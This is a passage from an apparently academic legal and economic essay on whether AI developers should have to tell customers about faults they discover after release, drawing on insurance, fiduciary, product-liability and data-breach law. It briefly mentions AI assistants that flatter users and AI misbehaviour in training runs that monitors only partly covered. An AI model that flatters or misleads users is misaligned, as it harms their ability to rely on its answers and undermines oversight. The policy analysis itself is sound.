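None of the three sets of standard terms contained a general promise to tell customers about a fault or fall in quality the developer discovered. The developers supplied the services largely "as is" and disclaimed any promise that the output would be accurate or the service free from errors. They also generally limited their liability to about what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. Under such a limit, a law firm that paid £1,500 a month and lost £300,000 because of a missing date could recover no more than £18,000, even if it proved a breach.

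OpenAI's terms included a warranty that its services would broadly match their documentation. If the documentation described a model as able to summarise long contracts, and an update removed that ability, the customer might have a claim. But the customer would first have to discover the fault, and the warranty did not oblige OpenAI to point it out.

Developers sometimes promise more openness outside their contracts, as OpenAI did after ChatGPT became too flattering. A customer could quote such a promise in a complaint but would struggle to enforce it as a contract term. Large customers can negotiate their own disclosure clause, with a named contact and a deadline, but small ones have to accept the standard terms or go to another developer with similar terms.

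### What public buyers ask for

Public bodies buy enough software to ask for better terms. In March 2025 a group of procurement specialists supported by the European Commission issued updated model clauses for public bodies buying AI, with a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. Under the full version, a supplier that has reason to think its system does not comply with the clauses must immediately correct it and inform the public body.

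This closely resembles Article 20, but a public body that adopts the clauses gets the protection now and can decide what counts as a failure. For example, a city council buying a tool to sort housing applications could require it to identify at least 98 per cent of the urgent ones. If the supplier's tests later showed 95 per cent, the supplier would have to tell the council, even if the shortfall broke no law. But the clauses are voluntary, and a council still needs someone able to choose a sensible figure.

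In an April 2025 memorandum on buying AI, the White House budget office told US federal agencies to seek contract terms that let them monitor a product's performance, and to ask vendors for notice before adding new AI features. In a second memorandum that December, on language models, it told agencies to obtain documents describing a model and a way for users to report unacceptable answers.

These terms help an agency find problems itself and learn of changes the vendor plans to make. Neither memorandum created a general duty for vendors to report declines in quality that they had found. The European clauses therefore come closer to a duty of candour, even though the American government has far more bargaining power than a city council.

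### Which known failures the duties reach

Customers have the most protection against security weaknesses, at least once attackers exploit them or personal data leaks. They have the least against falls in quality, although these are especially hard for them to detect. In the example of the faulty February update, a business that had built its own tool on the model could look for the fault in the developer's documentation, but a business that only used the summaries would have no statutory right to a warning.

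Harmful tendencies fall in between, because the post-sale duty to warn may apply if they endanger people or property.

| Known failure | Duties to tell customers now | Duties that begin later | What standard contracts usually add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service fault | NIS 2 notice of significant incidents, where appropriate, if the developer counts as a cloud company | Article 20, if the system is high-risk and the fault breaks the Act | Compensation for downtime for some customers |
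| Fall in quality | Article 53, for businesses that build on the model | Article 20, on the same conditions | Notice of some planned changes, but not of faults found afterwards |
| Harmful tendency | Article 53, for builders; post-sale duty to warn, if people or property are at risk and the court accepts that the duty covers the product | Article 20, on the same conditions | Usually nothing |
| Security weakness | Cyber Resilience Act, if attackers are exploiting it and the product is within the Act; data protection law, if personal data leaks | Publication of fixed vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act from December 2027 | Notice of personal data breaches |

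## Do the reasons for the insurance duty apply to AI developers?

Most of the reasons for the insurance duty apply to AI developers, but they support only a narrow duty. They are strongest when a small customer relies on a product every day and its developer knows of a fault that could still cost the customer money. They are weaker when a large customer could have bargained for a warning, or when disclosure would show only that the customer had paid too much.

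This reasoning is by analogy. No court appears to have applied utmost good faith to an AI developer, and lawyers who write about the doctrine and AI usually discuss the use of AI in insurance. For example, Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?* discusses whether an insurer must act when its AI monitoring shows that a policyholder's risk has changed.

The doctrine could extend to new kinds of contract, since courts have already applied it to a few besides insurance. According to *Good Faith and Insurance Contracts*, it is hard to find a single principle connecting them, because each has developed the idea for its own purposes. But a developer, as the seller, would owe the insurer's half of the duty, and Yeo, of the National University of Singapore, points out that courts have hardly begun to work out what that half requires.

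The argument for extending the duty has five premises:

1. The developer holds important facts about its product's failures.
2. Customers cannot get those facts at a reasonable cost.
3. The developer can share them cheaply.
4. Customers can act on them while the contract runs.
5. Private bargaining will not produce the sharing.

The Second Circuit relied on versions of the first three in *Unigard*, when it required an insurer to warn its reinsurer.

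### Finding out about a fault

A developer knows when it has changed a model, but its customers often do not. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) asked language models from five providers to act as venture investors and decide whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, after reading its pitch. Only the founder's name and university varied. Facchini ran the test in September 2025 and twice more in autumn 2026, using 248,400 requests in all. By autumn 2026, the providers had retired two of the four models tested in 2025 and withdrawn another from the access route the test used. The remaining model kept its name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size.

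Nothing in that model's answers revealed the change. An investment fund that had tested it for bias in 2025 would have kept relying on an outdated result until it tested the model again.

The developer's knowledge has limits too. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that developers of the most powerful models typically cannot see harms that depend on where and how a customer uses the models. The developer of the summarising tool knows that its summaries drop dates, but only the law firm knows which court filings relied on those summaries. Neither side can judge the damage alone, which is a reason for disclosure.

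Customers could test for themselves, and Mansfield would have excused silence about anything that a sensible inquiry would reveal. That exception covers an outage or a weakness that independent testers have already published, but not most falls in quality. If 400 businesses use the summarising tool, and a monthly test good enough to catch the February fault costs £500, together they would spend £200,000 a month to discover something the developer learned in March. The court in *Unigard* objected to the same kind of duplicated work.

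Disclosure can save more work here than in ordinary insurance, because a policyholder who describes his warehouse saves one insurer an investigation, while a developer that describes a fault can save hundreds of customers from having to find it themselves. The customers would also investigate less well than the developer. According to *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), developers of general-purpose models have know-how and evaluation resources that the companies building on their models typically cannot match.

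### Telling a million customers

A notice costs a developer almost nothing to send, but customers have to spend time reading it. A ceding insurer writes to a few reinsurers, all experts in the same trade, whereas a developer may have millions of customers who use its product for different things. If a million customers each spend ten minutes on a notice, they spend about 167,000 hours in total. If the fault matters to only one in a thousand, that is roughly 167 hours of reading for every customer who needed the warning.

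Davey explains that under the Marine Insurance Act 1906 a policyholder could comply with the duty of disclosure by handing over a vast, unsorted set of data with the material facts somewhere inside it. The insurer then had to do the analysis that disclosure was supposed to save. The Insurance Act 2015 therefore requires a business to present its facts in a way that would be "reasonably clear and accessible to a prudent insurer". Similarly, a developer that published its entire list of bugs would help hardly any customers, because they would have to find the relevant ones themselves.

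The "prudent insurer" test is also easier to apply than any test a developer could use. Most underwriters of a warehouse want to know about the same things, such as past fires. A missing date is material to a law firm but trivial to someone summarising film reviews, so no single "prudent customer" could set the standard. A developer would have to ask whether a fault matters to some recognisable group of its customers, and it may not know enough about them to answer. Disclosing faults still takes the developer much less effort than discovering them takes its customers, but only if the developer selects which faults to report.

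### Bad bargains and losses still to come

The best objection to a duty of candour after deployment comes from the English Court of Appeal's decision in *The Mercandian Continent*, where Lord Justice Longmore observed that an insurer cannot demand facts showing that it made a bad bargain. By the same reasoning, an AI customer with a year's contract has already agreed its price, so the developer would have no reason to tell it more.

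Whether the reasons apply depends on what the developer has learned. Suppose a law firm agrees in January to pay £1,500 a month for the summarising tool for a year. In March the developer's staff find that a rival's cheaper model writes equally good summaries, and that the February update makes their own model drop dates from long documents. The firm could use the news about the rival only to ask for a lower price or to leave, so the developer has no more reason to volunteer it than the shopkeeper had to report the fireworks store next door. But if the firm hears about the missing dates, it can check the original documents before a deadline passes.

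Some facts bear on both the value of the bargain and how the customer should use the tool. The missing dates also show that the firm is paying too much for what it gets, and it may well renegotiate. But the English objection fails if a sensible customer would also use the information in other ways, such as checking past work, keeping the tool away from certain tasks or warning its own clients, because the customer is then not merely regretting its bargain.

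A developer could reply that the firm accepted this risk, because the developer's standard terms offer the service "as is" and the price reflects that. The reply has some force against a claim that the summaries should have been perfect, but it is less convincing as a defence of silence. A customer can accept that faults will occur without accepting that the developer may hide the ones it finds. Telling the insurer about the fireworks store would prevent little, because the shopkeeper can see the store and move her stock away from the shared wall. The firm using the summarising tool could also take precautions, but it does not know about the danger, so telling it could prevent harm.

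This answers the English objection but does not supply a precedent. Even in California, an insurer that knows a certain model of oven overheats probably need not tell a baker who owns one, although the warning could help her prevent a fire. Requiring developers to give such warnings would go further than insurance law does. A closer model is the manufacturer's post-sale duty to warn, but that duty seldom helps a customer who loses only money. The argument therefore has to combine the economic reasoning behind the insurance duty with product liability's purpose of preventing harm, and some judges would be uncomfortable with that combination.

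### Customers who can leave or negotiate

Many AI customers can leave at short notice, like an insurer with a right to cancel. English courts have held that such a right does not oblige the policyholder to keep the insurer informed, and a developer would cite those decisions. But an insurer that cancels takes away protection the policyholder has paid for, whereas a developer whose customer leaves loses only future fees.

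The right to leave is also of little use to a customer with no reason to suspect a problem. Facchini reviewed providers' documents and found that providers promise neither an unchanging model nor notice of every change. Notice periods for changing or retiring models ranged from nothing to six months, and providers had missed the promised period in both cases that Facchini could check.

A more serious difficulty for the argument is that large customers can bargain for disclosure, and it is doubtful that this bargaining fails. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026) lists terms that an organisation buying AI should seek, including known limitations, model updates, notice of incidents, audit rights and help with moving to another supplier. A hospital group spending £20 million could probably get many of them. Experienced parties in insurance already ask for warnings. The reinsurance contract in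 *Unigard* had a notice clause, and English insurers that want information during a policy write their own clauses. For large customers, the insurance reasoning therefore supports at most a default rule of the kind the Second Circuit favoured, which the parties can replace with their own terms.

A small customer has no such opportunity. CMS's *LLM let you down?* describes consumers facing one-sided "clickwrap" contracts, which they accept by clicking a button, and says that the balance shifts only slightly in a business sale. Competition may not help these customers either, because a developer that promises candour on its own may lose sales to one that keeps quiet. If one developer announces twelve faults a year and its rival announces none, the first looks worse, even if the rival had twenty. Developers that sell mainly to businesses tend to publish more, so the market rewards openness to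 some extent, but their standard terms contain no general promise to report faults.

The insurance remedy would do little for either group. If the law firm undid its contract at the end of March, it would recover £4,500 in fees and still bear a £300,000 loss from a missed deadline. It would need damages, which American policyholders can claim. But an insurer that stays silent about an appeal right usually harms one policyholder, whereas a developer's silence for one month could harm every customer. If 2,000 firms each lost £10,000, damages would total £20 million. That is a reason to follow *Unigard* and require the claimant to prove an economic loss.

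### What happens at each renewal

English insurance law has a rule that could require frequent disclosure from AI developers if courts applied it to them. The duty to disclose revives when the parties renew an insurance contract or agree to change the risk. *Good Faith and Insurance Contracts* explains that disclosure matters only when the insurer can decide whether to adjust its rights and obligations and needs information to make that decision. Longmore added that an insurer also owes good faith when it seeks a change, so the rule does not apply only to policyholders.

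The insurance lawyer Gareth Thomas argues in *The Ongoing Duty of Good Faith* (Mondaq, 2001) that English law needs no post-contract duty beyond the one that arises when the parties alter or renew their contract. Thomas would require full disclosure at renewal, but only disclosure about the change when the parties alter the contract.

Applied to a fault that a developer finds on 10 March 2026, the rule gives very different results for different customers:

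| Contract | When disclosure would fall due | Longest lawful silence |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly subscription, renewing on the 1st | Before each renewal | 22 days |
| Three-year contract from 1 January 2026 | Before renewal on 1 January 2029, or before an agreed change that the fault affects | Almost 34 months |
| Pay-as-you-go access | Before each purchase | Until the customer's next request |

The monthly customer would be well protected because it makes a new contract on 1 April. The developer would then have to disclose even facts that bear only on price or on whether to stay, such as a plan to retire the model in June. But the developer could avoid this by having the subscription run until the customer cancels it. There would then be no renewal, and the customer would have only a right to leave. Life insurance in England usually works this way, so someone who pays each year's premium does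 not have to report a new illness.

For pay-as-you-go access, the rule becomes a continuous duty. A test like Facchini's would involve 248,400 separate purchases, and nobody would want a fresh disclosure before each one. In practice, as soon as the developer knew of the fault, it would have to warn the customer or stop serving the customer's requests. A court could avoid this result by treating every request as performance of one continuing agreement.

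The three-year customer does worst, although it has committed the most money and may have rebuilt its systems around the model. Fraser's reasoning in the Post Office case would favour this customer, because he treated long commitment and heavy investment as signs that the parties owed each other good faith.

An update in the second year might help the three-year customer if it counted as a change to the contract. But developers usually reserve the right to update their models, so an update is more like one party using a power it already has. Longmore found the English authorities on such cases "somewhat puzzling". Even if the update did count, the developer would have to disclose only what it knew before the update. It did not know about the missing dates when it installed the February update, so the customer would still have to wait.

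The remedy is weak here too, since a breach at renewal undoes only the renewal. The monthly law firm could recover its April fee of £1,500 but nothing for the missed deadline. The English rule shows that insurance law can require frequent disclosure, but it would protect customers according to how they pay, which has little to do with how much a fault could hurt them.

### A fiduciary duty instead

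In *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, the philosopher Lange (2026) argues for a continuing duty of candour without relying on insurance. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put another person's interests first. Lange argues that companies become fiduciaries when they run AI assistants that people use over long periods, because the developer controls how the assistant behaves, users cannot check whether it serves their interests, and they rely on it more as they tell it more about themselves.

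Those features alone are not enough, because employers have similar power over employees without being fiduciaries. The developer must also have undertaken to act for the user. Lange finds that undertaking in the product's design, because an assistant that seems attentive and concerned invites people to trust it, regardless of the terms of service. The assistant's purpose, how much personal information it invites, and how long people are meant to use it can all strengthen the case. A companion app easily qualifies, and Lange argues that a general-purpose assistant does too if someone has used it for months and set it up with personal instructions.

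Four duties follow: loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Under the duty of candour, the developer must give users notice of material changes before making them, explain its reasons in terms they can follow, let them keep their history where possible and give them time to leave. Lange cites survey evidence about a companion app whose developer changed the app's behaviour without saying so. The share of posts about mental health in the app's user community then rose roughly fivefold.

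The duty of care requires more than Mansfield's rule. A developer that could detect a harmful pattern across its users and does not look for it is in breach, even if it could not have prevented the harm. The duty of loyalty is stricter still. A developer that trains an assistant to keep people talking has a conflict of interest even if nobody is harmed, and if it cannot insulate its decisions from that interest, it must stop. Insurance law, by contrast, lets an insurer and its policyholder each pursue their own advantage, provided they are honest and disclose what they must.

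The insurance argument is a better fit for the businesses that use the summarising tool, because it depends on who knows about the fault and does not require the tool to have behaved like a friend or adviser. Lange leaves open what developers owe people who use AI because their employer chose it, or people who run models on their own computers. Lange proposes rules inside companies, not a legal claim that a customer could bring.

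Lange's practical measures mainly concern changes that a developer plans. Nobody could have given advance notice of the missing dates, because nobody knew about them until March. The underlying definition is wider. It requires disclosure when a user's exposure to risk changes materially, which would often cover a newly discovered fault. But the proposal does not specify how quickly a developer must report such a fault or what the report must include.

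The law professor Jack Balkin had earlier proposed treating digital companies in general as "information fiduciaries". Lina Khan and David Pozen objected that such companies have built-in conflicts with their users, that courts could not enforce the duty on that scale, and that the label might displace stronger regulation. Lange responds by limiting the duty to long-running assistants and presenting it as an addition to regulation.

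Kolt raises a separate problem with placing the duty on the AI agent itself. A human agent must tell the person he works for what he knows or should know, but researchers cannot yet reliably establish what an AI agent knows. Placing the duty on the developer largely avoids this problem, because emails, test results and customer complaints can show what its staff knew and when.

Lange's treatment of flattery also shows a weakness in any duty that developers can meet by sending notices. A developer can warn people when they sign up that its assistant tends to agree with them, but they forget the warning or assume that the present conversation is an exception. Lange therefore requires the assistant itself to be candid. Notifying customers of this kind of failure would achieve little unless the developer also corrected the model.

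## Would a duty to disclose known failures make developers look less hard for them?

A duty that covered only known failures would probably lead some developers to test less, because they would have to disclose any faults they found. Economists have studied this problem since the 1980s, mostly for sellers who learn something about their goods before a sale. In their models, the size of the effect depends largely on how the law treats a seller who chose not to look. Data-breach laws and hospital disclosure programmes provide some practical evidence, though more about the effects of disclosure than about testing.

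### Would sellers disclose anyway?

The argument that compulsory disclosure is unnecessary relies on the pressure Autor describes, in which buyers think less of sellers who stay silent. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, showed that this pressure works even on a seller with no rivals, such as one who sells apples in closed boxes that hold up to 100. He may say as little as he likes, but may not lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer assumes the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", the buyer expects exactly six. Vagueness never helps him, so he states the number. Paul Milgrom reached a similar result in *Good News and Bad News* (1981), where buyers assume that anything a salesman holds back is unfavourable.

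On this reasoning, customers should suspect a developer that never reports a fault. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions that the result depends on, and most of them fit AI products badly.

| Assumption | Does it hold for AI products? |
|---|---|
| Quality runs along a single scale | No. One update can improve a model's code and spoil its summaries |
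| The seller knows the quality and buyers do not | Partly. Anthropic took weeks to find faults in its own servers |
| Disclosure costs nothing | Partly. An email is cheap, but details of an unrepaired security weakness can help attackers |
| The seller has no rivals, or rivals whose decisions do not affect its own | No. A few large developers compete closely |
| Buyers will pay something for any improvement | Partly. Many never use the feature that improved |
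| Buyers all want the same thing | No. Some care most about speed and others about accuracy |
| Buyers draw the right conclusion from silence | Doubtful |
| Buyers know how quality varies across the market | No. Developers publish little about failures after release |

Close competition can discourage disclosure. Dranove and Jin describe a model in which neither of two rivals discloses, even though disclosure is free, because easy comparison would force their prices down. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI, put the share of deployments that depend on three model suppliers at over 80 per cent.

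Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, used a laboratory game to test whether people treat silence as bad news. One player held private information and chose whether to show it to another. The informed players showed good news and hid bad news, and many of their partners were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback. A customer who never learns about a hidden fault gets no such feedback.

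Timing is a further difficulty. Grossman's seller discloses to get a better price, but a developer that finds a fault in March, under a contract that fixed the price in January, has no incentive to disclose it before renewal.

### The cost of finding out

A more serious objection is that people can easily avoid a duty to disclose what they know by not finding out. Under American law, the seller of a house built before 1978 must disclose any lead paint he knows about but need not test for it, so a seller who has never tested has nothing to report. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company that limits its studies of side effects because it would have to publish the results.

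In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) model firms that can either pay to learn how much harm their products are likely to cause or stay ignorant. If the law allows silence, customers cannot tell a firm that conceals a bad result from one that never tested.

Suppose 100 firms each sell a different product. Half the products will do £10 of harm to each buyer and half will do £50, so the average is £30. Forty firms test their products. Twenty find £10 of harm and publish the result, while twenty find £50 and say nothing. Buyers now face eighty silent firms, sixty of which never tested, and the average harm among the eighty is £35. Buyers therefore have reason to think slightly worse of a silent firm, but a firm that knows its product does £50 of harm still gains by staying silent, because buyers will expect only £35.

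Suppose that prices fall by £1 for every £1 of harm that buyers expect. If firms may stay silent, a test has an even chance of raising the price by £25 and otherwise changes nothing, so it is worth £12.50 per unit sold. If firms must publish every result, buyers know that a silent firm has not tested, and they expect £30 of harm from its product. A test is then equally likely to raise or lower the price by £20, so on average the firm gains nothing. In the full model, a test keeps some value under compulsory disclosure because a firm that knows its product can set a better price, but that value is always lower than when the firm may stay silent.

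Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either rule can be better for society, because compulsory disclosure gives buyers everything that firms know, but voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more. In an earlier paper, *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), Shavell favoured compulsory disclosure for sellers. He found that sellers who may hide bad news gather too much information, since they keep searching for good news that will raise the price. Some AI developers' testing is similar, such as running many benchmarks to find one worth advertising, and customers would lose little if developers did less of it.

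The advantage that Polinsky and Shavell find in voluntary disclosure also comes entirely from more firms testing their products, learning that they are safe and telling buyers. Firms that find faults keep them secret, which does not help a law firm whose summaries are missing dates. The objection that a duty to disclose discourages testing has more force for AI, because a developer can repair a fault it finds, and a customer may be better off with a secret repair than with a fault that nobody looked for.

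### A worked example

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to spend $1 million testing a new version of its summarising model. There is a 20 per cent chance that the version has a serious fault, which the test would find. Early repair would save the developer $8 million in refunds and emergency work. Telling customers about the fault would cost it $4 million, mainly because some would leave.

| Legal rule | What the $1 million test is worth | Does the developer test? |
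|---|---|---|
| No duty to disclose | 0.2 × $8m = $1.6m | Yes |
| Duty to disclose known faults only | 0.2 × ($8m − $4m) = $0.8m | No |
| Duty to disclose known faults, plus $6m liability for faults it should have found, half of which come to light | $0.8m + (0.2 × 0.5 × $6m) = $1.4m | Yes |

In this example, a duty limited to known faults leaves customers worse off than no duty. Without a duty, the developer finds the fault and quietly repairs it, but under the limited duty it skips the test and the fault stays in the product. Making the developer liable for faults it should have found changes its decision, because skipping the test would then have an expected cost of $0.6 million.

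With these costs, a developer under no duty tests whenever the chance of a fault is at least 12.5 per cent, while one that must disclose known faults tests only when the chance is at least 25 per cent. The limited duty therefore prevents only the tests that fall between those figures. Adding the liability lowers the threshold from 25 to about 14 per cent, which removes most of the gap. But if fewer than one in six of the missed faults came to light, the developer in the example would go back to not testing.

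The example also assumes that customers would never notice a fault the developer hasn't found. Suppose instead that they noticed half of such faults and left in the same numbers as if the developer had told them. Skipping the test would then cost a further 0.2 × 0.5 × $4 million, or $0.4 million. The test would be worth $1.2 million even under the limited duty, and the developer would run it without any extra liability. The limited duty is therefore safer to impose when customers can detect faults themselves, and does most damage when only developers can find them.

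Developers also learn of many faults without looking for them. Complaints led Anthropic to the problems in Claude Code, for example, and it would have received them whatever it had decided about testing.

### Liability for not looking

Liability for missed faults would require courts to decide how much testing is enough. Bar-Gill and Porat (2017) show in *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* that such a rule could in theory produce the right amount of investigation, but they doubt that courts could apply it, because the right amount depends on what the seller suspected beforehand, which outsiders can seldom verify. A court could more easily ask whether a developer had any working system for finding and passing on faults. The Second Circuit used a similar test to define gross negligence in *Unigard*.

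Regulators have similar trouble when they prescribe tests. Polinsky and Shavell note that American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes with a 150-pound rider but not with a heavier one. A fixed list of tests for AI models would leave similar gaps and would probably go out of date faster.

Strict liability, which makes the seller pay for all harm whether or not it was careless, would avoid the problem. A firm that pays for every injury wants its customers to take precautions, so it has a reason to warn them. But AI developers' standard terms usually cap their liability at about a year's fees, which removes most of that motive. Bar-Gill and Porat add that strict liability amounts to a compulsory warranty, covering even problems that no investigation would have found.

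Raising the penalty for concealment may not work as expected either. In the model in Dye's *Optimal disclosure decisions when there are penalties for nondisclosure* (2017), a seller discloses less often when damages rise or when getting caught becomes more likely. This is probably because buyers who expect compensation will pay more for a product whose seller has disclosed nothing. That effect depends on the price not yet being agreed, so it should matter less when a developer finds a fault halfway through a contract.

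### Telling the customer after the deal

Bar-Gill and Porat also examine a rule that resembles a duty of candour after deployment. A homeowner suspects there is water under her foundations and could pay a surveyor to check. Under this rule she may sell without showing the buyer a bad report, but must hand it over once the sale is complete so that the buyer can repair the damage. Because the price is already settled by then, she has more reason to hire the surveyor than if she had to disclose before the sale, though less than if she never had to disclose.

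In their basic model, when the information is useful for repairs, disclosure after the contract always works better than a right to silence, and sometimes better than disclosure beforehand. Insurance law does nearly the reverse, requiring full disclosure before the contract and very little later.

The rule allows a seller to hide a known defect to get a better price, which many judges would find hard to accept. Bar-Gill and Porat would refuse to enforce a clause letting the buyer cancel on hearing bad news, because the seller would then lose the price and again have a reason not to look for defects. An AI customer on a monthly subscription can leave anyway, so the rule's advantage would be greatest for customers on long contracts, who also have the most to lose if the developer stays silent mid-term.

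### Records that developers avoid making

No study appears to have measured whether a disclosure duty changes how much AI developers test. Recent work on AI describes a closely related problem, that companies avoid writing down what they find. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have an incentive to suppress evidence of dangers unless they are required to document them and let outsiders examine the records. It cites common legal advice against putting dangers in writing, for example in an engineer's email to a supervisor about a possible liability in a design. Trout and colleagues likewise warn that companies bury the findings of post-incident investigations because those findings could become evidence of negligence.

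These warnings weaken the solution in the worked example. Liability for faults that a developer should have found encourages testing, but it also makes it riskier to keep emails that raise concerns. Participants at a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested safe harbours, which protect a company from some liability when it reports a problem. Trout and colleagues recommend compulsory disclosure of severe incidents alongside a voluntary, anonymised database like NASA's for aviation. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues more optimistically that transparency lowers the legal exposure of responsible developers. That may be true of a developer with a good record, but it is little reassurance to one that has just found a serious fault.

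The number of known failures also depends on how hard a developer looks. *Deviant Machines* (2026) calls the published incidents of AI misbehaviour a known undercount. OpenAI's monitors covered 20 per cent of the samples in the training runs behind two cases it reported, and Anthropic's first scan missed one of four incidents. Suppose two developers each have ten failures, and one checks a fifth of its records while the other checks them all. The first would report about two failures and the second ten. Customers comparing the two lists would choose the less careful developer, unless each list also stated how much the developer had checked.

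### Data breaches and identity theft

Among duties triggered by a company's own discovery, economists have the most data on data-breach notification laws. California's law took effect in 2003, and the other states followed over the next fifteen years. In *Do data breach disclosure laws reduce identity theft?*, Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011) used the staggered start dates to compare identity-theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009 in states with and without a law. They found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1 per cent on average. An early version of the study, with data only to 2006, had found no statistically significant effect.

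The result is modest and uncertain, partly because victims do not always report a theft and often do not know how the thief got their details. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) calls the question of whether these laws work "far from settled". Kesari's *Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* points out that the laws differ in whether companies must also tell regulators, whether victims can sue, and how likely harm must be before the duty applies. An average across them could hide laws that work well and laws that do nothing.

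None of this shows whether the laws made companies search less for breaches. A company with poor security logs discovers and reports fewer break-ins, so a fall in reported breaches could mean better security or less searching. Identity theft is a better measure because it does not depend on what companies choose to find out. Its modest fall suggests that any reduction in searching did not outweigh the laws' benefits.

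### Hospitals that admitted mistakes

Hospitals provide better evidence about the cost of disclosure, which the worked example put at $4 million. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. A study by Allen Kachalia and colleagues in the *Annals of Internal Medicine* (2010) covered claims from 1995 to 2007. The monthly rate of new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 per 100,000 patient visits, and the rate of lawsuits from 2.13 to 0.75. The typical time to resolve a claim fell from 1.36 years to 0.95, and monthly liability costs fell by more than half.

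The study compared one institution before and after the change, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in the later years, so the programme cannot account for all of the improvement. The university also employed its own doctors and insured itself, which made it easier to admit fault and pay. In 2018 Kachalia and another group of researchers compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted similar programmes with hospitals that did not. Some of the four had better trends in new claims and legal costs, and none had worse ones.

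The fear that candour brings ruinous litigation therefore has little support in medicine, but an AI developer's position is different. An injured patient often suspects that something went wrong, so an explanation may calm a dispute that was already likely, but a law firm that has not noticed a missing date may have no reason to complain until the developer's email arrives. A hospital also writes to one patient at a time, while a developer may have to write to thousands of customers on the same day. Michigan's openness was also voluntary, and it had built a system for paying people quickly.

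English hospitals have a statutory duty of candour, and the results there are less encouraging. The Department of Health and Social Care asked for evidence on the duty and published the responses in November 2024. Only 23 per cent of respondents thought providers complied correctly when an incident occurred, and 40 per cent thought people understood the duty's purpose. The respondents chose to take part, so these figures may overstate dissatisfaction.

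Enforcement has been light. The Care Quality Commission brought its first prosecution in 2020, nearly six years after the duty began, against a Plymouth hospital trust that had not been open with the family of a 91-year-old woman who died after an endoscopy. The trust had to pay £12,565. A penalty that small and that unlikely would not change the decision of the developer in the worked example. However, the number of incidents that staff reported to the health service's national database kept rising after 2014. Staff do not seem to have stopped looking for harm, although reporting was already growing and a hospital's managers cannot easily prevent a nurse from filing a report.

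### Notices that nobody reads

A duty of candour could also fail because customers ignore the notices. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that lawmakers favour disclosure because it looks cheap and offends few people, but that the people it is meant to help seldom read, understand or use it. A single form often contains too much, and people receive too many forms to attend to them all. Ben-Shahar and Schneider would abandon compulsory disclosure as a general method of regulation.

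AI customers would have to divide their attention among many notices. Suppose a company uses thirty software products and each supplier sends four fault notices a month. Somebody has to read 120 notices, or about six every working day, even though each supplier could reasonably say that four is not many.

One reply is that Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly criticise documents that ordinary people must use to make an unfamiliar choice, such as picking a mortgage. A business told that summaries produced between 10 February and 12 March may lack dates would be checking work it already understands. Another reply is that a notice can help people who never read it, because one technical specialist can act for a whole company. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) also observes that disclosure can push an organisation to reduce its errors, which benefits every customer.

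Defenders of disclosure also recommend simpler formats, and for years their favourite example was the hygiene grade that Los Angeles restaurants have had to display since 1998. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie reported in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20 per cent. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues showed that the result did not hold up with better data. A large salmonella outbreak had raised admissions across southern California before the grades began, and admissions fell just as much in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

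Simplicity alone may therefore achieve less than its defenders hope. The stronger case for notices about AI faults is that they can be specific. A developer can use its account records to notify only the customers that use the affected feature, and can tell them which dates and what kind of work to check. Sending fewer notices also means leaving out minor faults, and a developer that decides which faults are minor will be tempted to classify an embarrassing one that way.

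## What would a workable duty say, and how would it decide a case?

A workable duty would require an AI developer to warn affected customers about a serious failure within days of learning of it, and to pay for losses that a prompt warning would have prevented. Details such as whose knowledge counts and how long a developer may wait would be harder to settle.

An invented case helps test each choice. On 1 March 2027 a developer updates a model that reads scanned invoices, and the share of totals it misreads rises from 0.4 to 2.4 per cent. The developer's engineers see this on 10 March, tell no customers and repair the fault on 10 April. One customer, a wholesaler, processes 50,000 scanned invoices a month and loses $30 on each misread total. The fault causes 1,000 extra errors a month, so the wholesaler loses about $30,000, or $1,000 a day, during the month the developer stays silent.

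### What counts as knowledge

The narrowest rule would cover only what the developer actually knows. But in a large company, a support agent might hear of the fault on 4 March, an engineer might confirm it on 10 March, and a senior manager might learn of it on 20 March. If only the manager's knowledge counted, a developer could postpone its duty by passing bad news up slowly.

Bad news can move slowly even when nobody means to hide it, as happened with PHP, a programming language that by some estimates runs more than 70 per cent of websites. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that a developer found the first signs of a serious security flaw in 2024. The security team could not find a practical way to exploit it or agree on which of several imperfect repairs to use, and work stopped and restarted for months. The foundation,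 a nonprofit that pays some of PHP's developers, calls the delay "a structural failure".

The widest rule would also cover what the developer should have known, as section 10 of the Restatement does for dangerous products, but courts would then have to decide how much testing is enough. A report also doesn't always amount to knowledge. Between July and October 2026, the PHP team published 15 flaws and handled more than 100 reports that were invalid, duplicates or impossible to reproduce. A developer that had to warn its customers about every report would send mostly false alarms.

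A better rule would cover both actual knowledge and what English judges in *The Star Sea* called blind-eye knowledge, where someone suspects the truth and chooses not to look. The developer would count as knowing of a failure once anyone whose job includes assessing faults had good reason to believe it existed. In the invoice case, that date is 10 March. If forty customers had complained by 5 March and the engineers had put off looking because they feared what they would find, the date would be 5 March.

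### How serious the failure must be

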